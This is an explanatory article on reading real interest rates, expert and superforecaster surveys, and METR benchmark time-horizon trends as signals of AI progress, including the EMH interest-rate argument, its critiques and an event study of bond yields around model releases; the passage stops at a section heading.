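# Market prices, surveys and benchmark trends as signals of AI progress

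## What are the three signals, and what are they used to forecast?

Forecasters of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) rely mainly on three kinds of evidence. Economists infer investors' expectations from asset prices, especially interest rates and share prices. Survey researchers ask AI practitioners, experienced forecasters and the general public for dates and probabilities. Researchers who test AI systems plot the scores of successive models and extend the trend.

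Of the three signals, only survey answers are themselves forecasts. Bond traders are pricing loans and test designers are comparing products, so using a bond yield or a benchmark score to predict when a technological upheaval will happen requires several further steps of argument. Much of the dispute over these signals is about those steps.

### A current example of each

Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, are U.S. government bonds whose principal rises with consumer prices. A buyer who holds one to maturity earns a set return above inflation, called the real yield or real interest rate. The 30-year TIPS auctioned on 20 August 2026 had a real yield of 2.973%, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). No auction since the Treasury revived the 30-year version in 2010 had produced a higher one. On 24 September the yield was still about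 2.95% (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026), up from 2.58% the previous December (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026).

Economists interested in AI watch this yield because people who expect AI to make them far richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save, and borrowers must then offer higher interest rates. Other things also move the yield, and Tipswatch attributed the 2026 rise mostly to an inflation shock. The Treasury takes the official figure from a smooth curve that it fits each day to indicative bid prices, not from any single trade (U.S. Treasury, *Daily Treasury Rates*, 2026).

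Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) give a real interest rate without requiring an inflation forecast. Lange (2026) reported in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* that on 3 December 2026 an ordinary 10-year Treasury note yielded 5.08% and 10-year TIPS yielded 2.95%. The gap of 2.13 percentage points is roughly the inflation rate that investors expect over the decade, though it also includes a premium for the risk that inflation turns out higher.

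One source of the survey signal is the Forecasting Research Institute, which polls a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people picked for proven accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). In April and May 2026 it asked when artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would arrive. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system that is on sale and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, for no more than five times the cost of human labor.

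The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's 2047. Both dates carry a condition that is easy to drop in retelling. They assume that AGI comes before 2100 at all, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Fold that doubt back in, and the experts' answers imply a chance of AGI by 2050 nearer to 40% than to 50%. (The sum is rough, because medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly.)

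A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tracked time horizons on software tasks for models released since 2019. In January 2026, it fitted an exponential curve to these horizons and found that they had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and about every 131 days since 2023 (METR 2026).

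METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models lagged on work that calls for judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

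The slope of such a fit is more robust than any single horizon estimate. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's estimates of how long people take on the tasks were wrong by as much as people's times differ from one another.

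### Three targets

A forecast about AI may have any of three targets, which are often confused. The first is capability, or what AI systems can do. The second is economic effect, or how their use changes output, wages, profits and prices. The third is the arrival of transformative AI, or when AI changes living standards on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or threatens human survival. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a threshold of capability with a cost limit. AGI in this sense would not be transformative as soon as it went on sale, and AI might become transformative without reaching that threshold.

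The Institute's own panel appears to hold a similar view. Besides forecasting the date of AGI, the panelists rated how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity, level 9 to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 9 or above, while their median answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Comparing an average with a figure derived from medians is loose, but the gap suggests that many panelists expect an upheaval before any system meets the strict definition of AGI, or even if none does.

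AI capabilities can also advance faster than their economic effects. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can do all jobs. The tasks behind this measure are self-contained, can be scored automatically, and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Real jobs involve working with colleagues, relying on context from earlier work, and pursuing goals that a program can't score.

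| Signal | Capability | Economic effect | Arrival of transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year real yield | Only by assuming that investors follow the technology and trade on what they learn | Direct, but mixed with inflation risk, government borrowing and much else | Only by assuming that investors who expect it save less, and that nothing else explains the yield |
| Expert panel's date | Direct for the AGI that the question defines, as opinion | Direct if the question names it, as opinion | Direct if the question names it, as opinion |
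| Fitted benchmark trend | Direct, for the kinds of task in the benchmark | Only by assuming that the skill carries over to real jobs and that firms adopt it | Only by assuming that the trend lasts and that some score marks the threshold |

Surveys look like the most versatile of the three signals, since researchers can ask about any target. But respondents stake nothing on their answers, which measure only what they believe.

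The benchmark trend shows how much the extra assumptions matter. In early March 2026, METR's estimate of the time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was about 12 hours. A working year, about 2,000 hours, is 7.4 doublings further on. AI systems would reach it in early 2030 if the horizon doubles every 196 days, or in the autumn of 2028 if it doubles every 131 days. The data give little reason to prefer one pace over the other, yet the choice shifts the date by more than a year. Either date applies only to year-long software tasks with clear success criteria. The trend cannot support the separate claim that AGI, or anything an economist could detect, would arrive on the same date.

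### Crowd forecasts and prediction markets

Crowd forecasts and prediction markets often appear alongside these signals, and writers tend to lump them together. A crowd forecast pools the judgments of many people, usually with no money at stake, so it belongs with surveys. The organizer decides how much weight each person gets. A prediction market belongs with asset prices because traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if an event happens. A price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%, and traders who stake more money have more influence on that price.

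The best-known crowd forecast of AGI is on Metaculus, a website where volunteers post probabilities. As of February 2026, its forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The 50% date is 17 years earlier than the median expert's on the Institute's panel, but the two groups answered different questions. Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions, one of which requires robotic skills, but it doesn't require long stretches of independent work. 80,000 Hours also suspects that people with an unusual interest in AI are overrepresented on the site.

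Prediction markets have difficulty with distant dates. Suppose a contract pays one dollar in ten years if AGI has arrived, and every trader thinks the chance is 50%. A trader who can earn 5.08% a year on a Treasury note will pay only about 30 cents, because the money earns nothing until the contract settles. Someone who read the price as a probability would wrongly conclude that traders put the chance at 30%. Platforms can reduce this problem by paying interest on stakes, but they can't make these markets work for the catastrophic half of the definition of transformative AI, because a contract on human extinction never pays anyone. Prediction markets are most useful for questions that settle within a year or so.

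### How to score a forecast

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. Ranges can be tested the same way. If a forecaster gives 20th and 80th percentiles for many quantities, about 60% of the true values should fall between them.

Calibration alone is cheap. If one question in five on some list comes true, a person who answers "20%" to every question is perfectly calibrated and has told nobody which ones to worry about. The Brier score, the usual measure for yes-or-no questions, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

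- Forecast of 80%, event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- Forecast of 80%, event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The forecaster's score is the average over all questions, where lower is better and zero is perfect. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, whatever the outcomes. A forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time averages 0.16.

A score is hard to interpret on its own because some sets of questions are easy. Forecasters therefore compare it with the score of a simple rule that needs no insight. If the rule scores 0.16 and the forecaster scores 0.12, the forecaster's error is a quarter lower, and that reduction is the measure of skill. The two rules that matter most for AI are "no change", which assumes the latest value will stay the same, and "same trend", which assumes growth will continue at its past rate.

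*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reviews a forecast, made in mid-January 2026, of the longest time horizon that would be measured by the end of the year. The longest measured at that point was about five hours, so the "no change" rule gave five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so the "same trend" rule gave somewhat less than 20. Cotra suspected that the pace had quickened and set her median at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. By early March, ten months before the forecast was due, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

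The "no change" forecast had already done badly, but beating it doesn't show that Cotra has skill, since extending the trend would also have beaten it. Her skill depends on whether the year-end figure is closer to her forecast of 24 hours than to the trend line, and there is more than one such line. Starting from five hours in mid-January, a doubling every 196 days leads to about 17 hours by 31 December, and a doubling every 131 days leads to about 32, so her forecast may beat one baseline and lose to the other. Measurements in this range are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it then had.

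In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would reach by the end of the year at the stricter success rate of 80%. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. Extrapolating from 1.5 hours would have given about 3.7 hours with METR's slower doubling time and about 5.8 with the faster one, so the median forecast was below both. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

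### Why the track records are thin

Forecasters can be scored only on questions that have resolved, and few questions about AI have. Over 20 questions, someone who is right 80% of the time would get 16 right on average, give or take about two, and someone who is right 70% of the time would get 14. Telling the better forecaster from the worse one with any confidence takes a couple of hundred questions. Those questions should also be independent, but questions about AI seldom are, because one unexpectedly strong model can settle a dozen of them in the same direction on the same day.

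Forecasts of transformative AI cannot be scored in advance. A forecast of 2050 has no score until AI transforms the world or 2050 passes without it, and by then the score is of little use to anyone who had to plan. Whether the event has happened can also be a matter of opinion. The Institute's AGI question resolves when more than half of its panelists agree that AGI exists, so the panel is in effect forecasting its own future vote. A bond yield never resolves in this way because it is not a prediction of a specific event.

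The usual remedy is to score people on short-range questions and trust the best scorers on long-range ones. 80,000 Hours doubts that this works, because superforecasters earned their reputation on near-term current events and their skill may not extend to distant, radically new ones. Forecasts can also be checked before their questions resolve. A forecaster who can predict that next year's estimate will be shorter ought to shorten this year's, so sound estimates should not drift steadily in one direction. The Metaculus median was 50 years away as recently as 2020, then fell dramatically before rising by two years in the year to February 2026. The long fall could mean that forecasters were slow to respond to news, or that the news repeatedly came as a real surprise, and a single series is not enough to tell which.

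## What should interest rates do if investors expect transformative AI?

Inferring a forecast of AI from bond yields requires a theory of why people save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set out such a theory in *AGI and the EMH*, a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect public information.) Because long-term real interest rates were low at the time, they concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI in the next 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit. They have since turned the post into an academic paper, last revised in 2026, and other economists have disputed most of the steps in the argument.

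### Why people who expect to be rich or dead save less

An extra $100 means more to someone living on $1,000 a month than to a millionaire. People who expect to be far richer next year therefore have little reason to save today, and may want to borrow so they can spend some of that wealth now. Economists call this consumption smoothing. If most people want to borrow, the interest rate has to rise until enough people will lend. The prospect of extinction also raises interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money.

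To get a formula, take a person who is deciding whether to lend one dollar for a year at a real interest rate r. She gives up a dollar's worth of enjoyment now and gets back 1 + r dollars later, but a dollar next year is worth less to her than a dollar today. She is impatient, she may not be alive, and if she is richer by then, the dollar will do less for her. How much less depends on a number called risk aversion, written γ. With γ = 1, doubling her consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. With γ = 2, the value falls to a quarter. The market rate is the one at which she is just willing to lend, and for small values it comes to

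r = ρ + γg + δ

where ρ is impatience, g is the yearly growth of consumption and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. Chow and colleagues count δ as part of ρ. They set ρ at 1% and γ at 1, which gives, with no risk of extinction:

- 2% growth: 1% + 1 × 2% = 3%
- 30% growth: 1% + 1 × 30% = 31%

The paper's benchmark for transformative AI that goes well is growth of 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. The Industrial Revolution also sped up growth about tenfold. Real rates in the paper's data never went above 5%. The choice of γ matters a lot. At γ = 2, growth of 30% would imply a rate of 61%, but growth of 2% would already imply 5%, which is more than long-term lenders have usually earned.

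Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds about one point to the interest rate, but this approximation fails when the risk is large. In the post's example, humanity has a 50% chance of dying out within the year, and incomes otherwise stay the same. Someone who borrows $10 at zero interest repays $5 on average, so borrowing is a bargain until the interest rate reaches 100%. At that rate, she repays $20 if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't, which averages $10.

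Expectations of an AI-driven boom and of human extinction both raise interest rates, so an observer can use rates as a signal of transformative AI without knowing which outcome investors have in mind. Share prices are harder to interpret because extinction would make shares worthless, while a boom might raise their prices sharply.

Demand for loans should also push rates up. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, now an economist at the University of Virginia, said that technology companies' borrowing to build data centers was probably raising rates already. But central bankers disagree even on the direction, and *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) describes the split at the Federal Reserve. Governor Michael Barr expects AI to increase investment and reduce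 household saving, and he has slightly raised his estimate of the long-run real rate. Kevin Warsh, the chair, and Stephen Miran, then a governor, expect AI to expand the economy's capacity so much that the Fed can hold rates lower for some time without causing inflation.

The two camps are partly answering different questions. Warsh and Miran are discussing the rate the Fed can set while supply runs ahead of demand. The formula gives the rate that balances saving and borrowing after such episodes. People who use interest rates to forecast AI therefore look at 10- and 30-year yields and ignore the Fed's overnight rate.

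### When investors are unsure

Bond investors aren't certain about AI, so the question is how much a chance of it would raise interest rates. Suppose a bond pays one inflation-adjusted dollar in 30 years and nothing before then. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that a payoff could be worth nothing if humanity is extinct or if everyone already has all they could want. If investors put a total probability of p on those two outcomes, and expect AI to change nothing otherwise, they will pay only 1 − p times what they would have paid if they had ruled those outcomes out.

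The yield is the yearly return that turns the bond's price into a dollar over 30 years, so it spreads this loss of value over the whole period. With continuous compounding, the yield rises by −ln(1 − p)/30. If p = 20%, the bond loses a fifth of its price and the yield rises by −ln(0.8)/30, or about 0.7 percentage points. For a 10-year bond, the divisor is 10.

| Chance that the payoff is worthless by the time the bond matures | Rise in the 10-year yield | Rise in the 30-year yield |
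|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23.0 points | 7.7 points |

If investors were nearly certain of transformative AI within 30 years, the 30-year yield would be far outside its historical range, so low or middling yields are good evidence that they are not nearly certain. If they saw a one-in-five chance, the yield would be 0.7 points higher, and it has moved by more than that for ordinary reasons. It rose by two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Christensen and Rudebusch note that estimates of the long-run real rate have climbed by about one point since 2020. They could not trace most of the rise to news about deficits, AI or monetary policy, and they call it a puzzle.

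One can also use the formula to infer p from the yield. The 30-year real yield was about 2.95% on 24 September 2026. The inferred p depends largely on what that yield would have been if investors had not considered transformative AI, which nobody knows. If it would have been 2%, the extra 0.95 points correspond to p = 25%. If it would have been 1%, p is 44%, and if zero, p is 59%.

Shorter-term bonds are better evidence of what investors expect in the near future. The 10-year real yield was also 2.95% on 3 December 2026. Even if it would have been zero without AI, that allows at most about a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2036. For bond investors to see an even chance by then, the 10-year real yield would have to be about −4% without AI.

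The strongest claims about what interest rates imply for AGI have ignored the maturity of the bond. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) called a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years. But a one-year rate depends on what lenders expect over one year, so it could be 1.2% even if everyone were sure of AGI in 2035. The 30-year rate of 1.6% in the same passage is more relevant, and it is compatible with a one-in-five chance of AGI if the rate would otherwise have been 0.9%.

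Chow and colleagues used long rates and a fuller model in which either extinction or 30% growth could begin in any year. With no chance of transformative AI, the model's 30-year real rate was 2.8%. With the yearly probabilities that the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra published in 2022, which add up to about 45% by 2043, it was 5.9%. The rate depended little on whether the AI would be safe, at 5.8% if extinction was ruled out and 6.3% if transformative AI was certain to cause it.

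The largest increases come from shorter timelines. A 50% chance within five years added 13 points to the 30-year rate, and a 50% chance within ten years added 6.5. These figures are higher than the table above would suggest because the model assumes that the yearly chance stays the same afterwards. A 50% chance in every five-year period compounds to 98% over 30 years, and a 50% chance per decade compounds to 87.5%. A 20% chance by 2043, which grows to about 30% over the full 30 years in the model, added only 1.1 points.

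That is smaller than the model's error with AI left out, when it gave 2.8% and the actual rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues respond that the change between scenarios matters more than the level. This is a fair response for a change of 13 points, but much less so for a change of one. Real rates also have no obvious floor. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%.

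Halperin now draws a modest conclusion from interest rates. On 31 March 2026, when the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, he told a Mercatus Center interviewer that this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms, and far below what it would be if investors shared the expectations of people in San Francisco. He took it as evidence against 30% growth any time soon, but said that 5% growth would be hard to detect from rates. The rise of 0.2 points between March and September does not change this, because even if AI explained all of it, p would have gone up by at most six percentage points, and the 2026 inflation shock could explain part of the rise.

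### Have growth and real rates moved together?

The formula would be of little use if real rates had not followed growth in the past, and several earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship. Chow and colleagues attribute this to how those studies measured real rates. With ordinary government bonds, a researcher has to subtract an estimate of expected inflation, which is usually extrapolated from recent inflation. In September 2023, U.S. inflation over the past year was 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7% for the year ahead. Using the past figure instead of the forecast would have made the real rate look one percentage point lower.

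Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, avoided the problem by using yields on inflation-linked bonds where these existed. Elsewhere, they subtracted ten-year inflation forecasts from nominal yields, taking the forecasts from a survey of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. They then compared ten-year real rates with forecast growth over the same period. Each extra percentage point of expected consumption growth was associated with a real rate 0.65 points higher in the inflation-linked sample and 0.19 points higher in the broader one. Comparisons of changes over time, which they trust more, gave estimates from about 0.2 to 1, averaging 0.53.

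These results support the direction of the effect, but changes in expected growth accounted for only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes of the real rate, so most of the variation came from other things. The sample also contains nothing like transformative AI. To limit noise, it excludes cases in which forecasters changed their growth estimate by more than half a point between surveys, though the results reportedly mostly held with those cases included. Applying the average estimate to a jump from 2% to 30% growth gives a rise of about 15 points in the real rate, which is half of what the formula implies but would still be obvious. This is an extrapolation to a change more than 50 times the size of any revision in that sample. For a jump to 5% growth, the rise would be about 1.6 points. By comparison, long real rates have risen by some 3.5 points since their lows during the Covid pandemic,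 and Halperin thinks the main cause was probably central banks' fight against inflation.

The 2023 version planned a test of causation using patent announcements but left it unfinished. Andrews and Farboodi summarize the 2026 version as finding that medium-term real rates rise with both expected and realized growth across countries. Such a correlation has other possible explanations. Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, pointed out that growth and interest rates have both drifted down for decades, so what look like many data points may amount to two downward trends. He added that a wave of good investment opportunities could raise borrowing first and growth later, with no change in how much households save. This second explanation weakens the theory more than the forecast, because rates would still rise ahead of a boom.

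Evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates is necessarily indirect, so Chow and colleagues cite studies of people whose own life expectancy changed. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings fit the idea that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future, but they don't show what happens to market interest rates when everybody faces the same risk at once.

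### Reasons the rate might stay low

The formula treats growth as known. When growth is uncertain, people also save as insurance against bad outcomes, which lowers the rate by ½γ² times the variance of growth. AI might make some people rich and put others out of work, and workers who fear losing their jobs will want to save more.

A small change to the example with p shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose again that AI makes the 30-year payoff worthless in 20% of futures. In another 10%, AI leaves the investor poor enough that the payoff is worth three times as much to her as it would be otherwise. (With γ = 2, this takes a cut of about 42% in her consumption.) The average value of the payoff is then 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1, the same as without AI, so the yield does not change even though she sees a 30% chance of an upheaval.

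Chow and colleagues tested a milder version in 2023. With a 20% chance that the economy stagnates at zero growth by 2053, Cotra's timelines still raised the 30-year rate by 2.1 percentage points, down from about three. But stagnation doesn't make anyone poorer than they are today, so the test leaves out the most important fear, which is that people will end up worse off.

Halperin gave a fuller answer in the Future of Life Institute's September 2025 podcast *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*. He said people influence interest rates roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the saving of those who grow rich matters more than the saving of those who don't. If workers fear unemployment for five years and the owners of AI then enjoy a five-year boom, today's ten-year rate would average the two periods and still be higher. He also finds it hard to imagine an economy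 growing by 30% a year while most people get worse off. He still counts inequality among the two or three best objections to his argument.

In two models by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, the effect of expected transformative AI on interest rates depends heavily on who gains from it. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), automation shifts income from workers to whoever controls the AI systems, and each household's share of that control depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to accumulate capital and accept low returns on it, because owning it gives them a claim on the AI systems. Lending money means giving up part of that claim, so households demand a high interest rate to do it. One-year interest rates in the model rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

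The later model reaches nearly the opposite result. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the risk-free rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares, rises from 6% to more than 20%. In the mechanism Andrews and Farboodi describe, good news about AI moves wealth toward households that own risky assets. The households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less, so they buy bonds for safety and yields fall. Even with very fast adoption of AI, the effect on long-term yields is small and negative.

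The two models disagree because they start from different assumptions about what wealth buys and who holds the bonds, and today's data can't settle either question. The later model undermines the forecasting method more. If it is right, investors could be confident that a boom is coming while the 30-year yield stayed where it is. Their optimism would show up in the return they expect from shares, which can't be observed directly like a bond yield. Neither mechanism weakens the effect of extinction risk.

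Others have proposed reasons specific to the bond market. Andrews and Farboodi cite work suggesting that AI profits may go to wealthy households that save much of their income and want safe assets. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, the economists Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron question whether falling Treasury yields mean that investors expect less growth. The U.S. government is heavily in debt, and faster growth would make it a safer borrower, which by itself would lower the rate it pays.

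Another objection, from the writer Nicholas Decker, is that "economic growth" covers both more of the same goods and goods that people could not buy before at any price (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, 2025). The formula assumes that a dollar is worth less to a richer person. But if AI brings treatments that add decades to life, a dollar might buy something far more valuable in 2045 than anything on sale now. People would save for it, and rates could fall as AGI approached.

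Chow and colleagues accept the logic, and their 2023 paper lists new goods as an exception to the rule. Halperin illustrates it with a member of Genghis Khan's horde, who could do little with an extra dollar except buy another horse. But he doubts that new goods matter enough to reverse the effect, because higher growth has tended to go with higher real rates even though new goods have arrived throughout modern history. A commenter on Decker's *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* similarly thinks that new goods have slowed but not stopped the fall in the value of an extra dollar as people get richer. Whether this would hold for AI is an open question, because new goods might make up an unusually large share of the growth it produces. Halperin knows of no study that has split past growth into new goods and more of existing ones.

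### Can anyone profit from being right?

Chow and colleagues argued that interest rates can be informative even if most households never think about AI, because a few well-funded traders who expect rates to rise can sell government bonds until the price reflects what they know. When interest rates rise by one percentage point, a bond loses a percentage of its price roughly equal to its duration, which is the average time until it pays out. They estimated that a fund of long inflation-linked bonds with a duration of 20 years would lose about 60% if rates rose by three points. Across the Treasury market, they estimated that a three-point rise confined to bonds longer than ten years would earn traders who had bet on it about $1 trillion.

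In his post, Jakob argues that an informed trader would not bet on rising rates. He gives the example of a machine that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. The day before AI arrives, the machine is worth nothing, because its owner will soon be either dead or too rich to care about $100. A buyer one day earlier would know this and also pay nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day back to the present. A bet on rising rates differs only in that it can pay off before AI arrives, if enough other people start to expect transformative AI in time for the winner to enjoy the money. On this view, it is a bet on when ordinary savers will change their minds. Jakob estimates that tens of millions of people would have to save less before the rate moved, and he compares the rate to a poll of the upper middle class in America and Europe.

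The reasoning holds only if money is worthless in every future with transformative AI. In the comments on *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, a reader named Carl said he knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon and were betting on it. They gave some probability to futures in which property rights survive, and they bought AI shares because the returns were better than from betting on interest rates. Jakob agreed, saying he had accepted the all-or-nothing definition only for the sake of argument. If informed investors buy shares instead, bond yields may reflect little of what they know.

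Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They conceded that the bet fails if AI kills everyone before other investors notice, but thought few people should find such a sudden extinction likely. They also noted that borrowing avoids the problem, because someone who expects extinction can take out a long loan at today's rate, spend the money now, and benefit whether or not the market ever agrees.

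Traders also face practical obstacles. A trader who correctly bets on higher rates by 2040 may go broke in 2030 if rates fall first, and the bet ties up money that could earn a return elsewhere. Halperin acknowledges good evidence that prices are less accurate when a bet takes years to pay off, so he trusts interest rates more as evidence against very short timelines than as evidence about the 2040s. One commenter on the original post said that nobody at Jane Street, a large trading firm, makes multi-year bets on interest rates with the firm's money, and that anyone who wanted to would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund built around the expectation of rapid AI progress, had about $1.5 billion in September 2025, less than 0.01% of the $17 trillion of privately held Treasuries that the post counted in 2023.

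### Did investors reject the idea or never consider it?

A low yield could mean that investors considered the case for transformative AI and found it weak, or that hardly any of them had considered it. A forecaster should give the yield a lot of weight in the first case and almost none in the second, but can't tell which case applies from the yield alone.

One commenter on the 2023 post argued firmly that investors were not paying attention to how AI might affect interest rates. Share prices are informative, he said, because analysts spend their days studying companies' products and customers, and traders who do this well get more money to trade with. He thought a search of trading firms' internal messages would find no comparable work on AI and interest rates. Others replied that this was hard to believe when AI was so much in the news, and that it hardly mattered, because if trading on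 a belief could earn a trillion dollars, somebody had a strong incentive to find it.

Commenters in the same thread debated Covid-19 as a test case. American share prices began to crash on 20 February 2020. Some commenters had been stocking up on supplies two weeks earlier, and they saw the delay as a failure by investors to act on public facts. One changed his mind after checking the daily case counts. On 21 February, for the first time, at least three countries besides China reported ten or more new cases in a day, so investors may have been waiting for proof that the virus was spreading abroad. The episode suggests that prices can react within days once evidence is concrete, but may not react much to a good argument made in advance. In 2023, the case for transformative AI was closer to an argument made in advance.

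In September 2025 Halperin told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that very few people in finance had been thinking about the subject two or three years earlier, but that more now were and the ideas were still spreading. Investment banks had begun to publish estimates of AI's effect on long-run growth, but their average ten-year growth forecasts had barely changed. He had not seen a definitive survey of what traders believe, and he warned that one might mislead anyway, because prices depend on the trader who is undecided between buying and selling, and that trader may be better informed than the average. Halperin is considerably more bullish on transformative AI than he thinks bond investors are, and he now spends at least half of his research time on the economics of AI.

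If no bond traders paid attention to AI, yields would not react when a laboratory released a better model. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fall in response to such releases.

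## How have bond yields moved as AI advanced?

Andrews and Farboodi, economists at MIT and Cornell, found that yields fell, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. They ran an event study, which tests whether prices move unusually around the dates when news arrives.

### Thirty model releases

The study covers OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, chosen because their models ranked most consistently near the top of Arena, a website where people pick the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and December 2025, the four companies released major versions of their flagship models on 30 dates, 16 of them in 2025.

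Treasury yields at some maturities fell by more than 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on average, measured from 30 trading days before an AI model release. They were still lower 30 trading days, or about six weeks, after it. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot fully explain the drop.

Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi note that outsiders often see models early. METR, for example, had GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. But a week of early access doesn't fully explain a fall that began two or three weeks before release, unless rumors were also moving the bond market.

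The release dates are also close together. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the whole period has only about 800, so many days fall in several windows. The authors therefore used a regression that splits each day's change in yields among all the nearby releases. If a day falls 3 days after one release and 12 days before another, its change counts toward both the typical "3 days after" effect and the typical "12 days before" effect. This works fully only if every release has the same effect, and the authors call it an imperfect solution.

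### Could the falls be luck?

Yields move for many reasons, so they will sometimes fall near model releases by chance. To test for this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of placebo dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real set, and ran the same regression on each. The p-value is roughly the share of placebo sets that produced a movement at least as extreme as the real one. For 10-year Treasuries, it was below 0.01 with a window of 15 trading days on either side of the release, and 0.04 with a window of 30.

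They tested 12 yield series, though, so one could look remarkable by chance. They corrected the p-value for this by comparing the most extreme movement among all 12 series with the most extreme movement in each placebo set. A second test keeps the real release dates and shifts the yield data backward or forward by up to 199 trading days. This allows for the possibility that one company's release prompts another's, but it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025.

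| Corrected p-value | Placebo dates, 15 days | Placebo dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 releases | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" releases | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" releases | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The p-value of 0.039 in the first row means that random dates would produce a movement this large about 4% of the time. This is evidence against the combined assumption that release dates are random within each year and unrelated to yields. It does not mean there is a 96% probability that AI news moved the bond market. The p-value would also be small if companies happened to release models when yields were falling for other reasons.

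The paper's baseline was the 30-day window, where the corrected p-value is 0.132, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. This doesn't show that the fall reversed, because a longer window includes more unrelated news, which makes the same fall harder to detect. The paper's rule for combining the two windows is to double the smaller p-value, which gives 0.078. The evidence for all 30 releases together is therefore suggestive but not firm.

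### Faster and slower news

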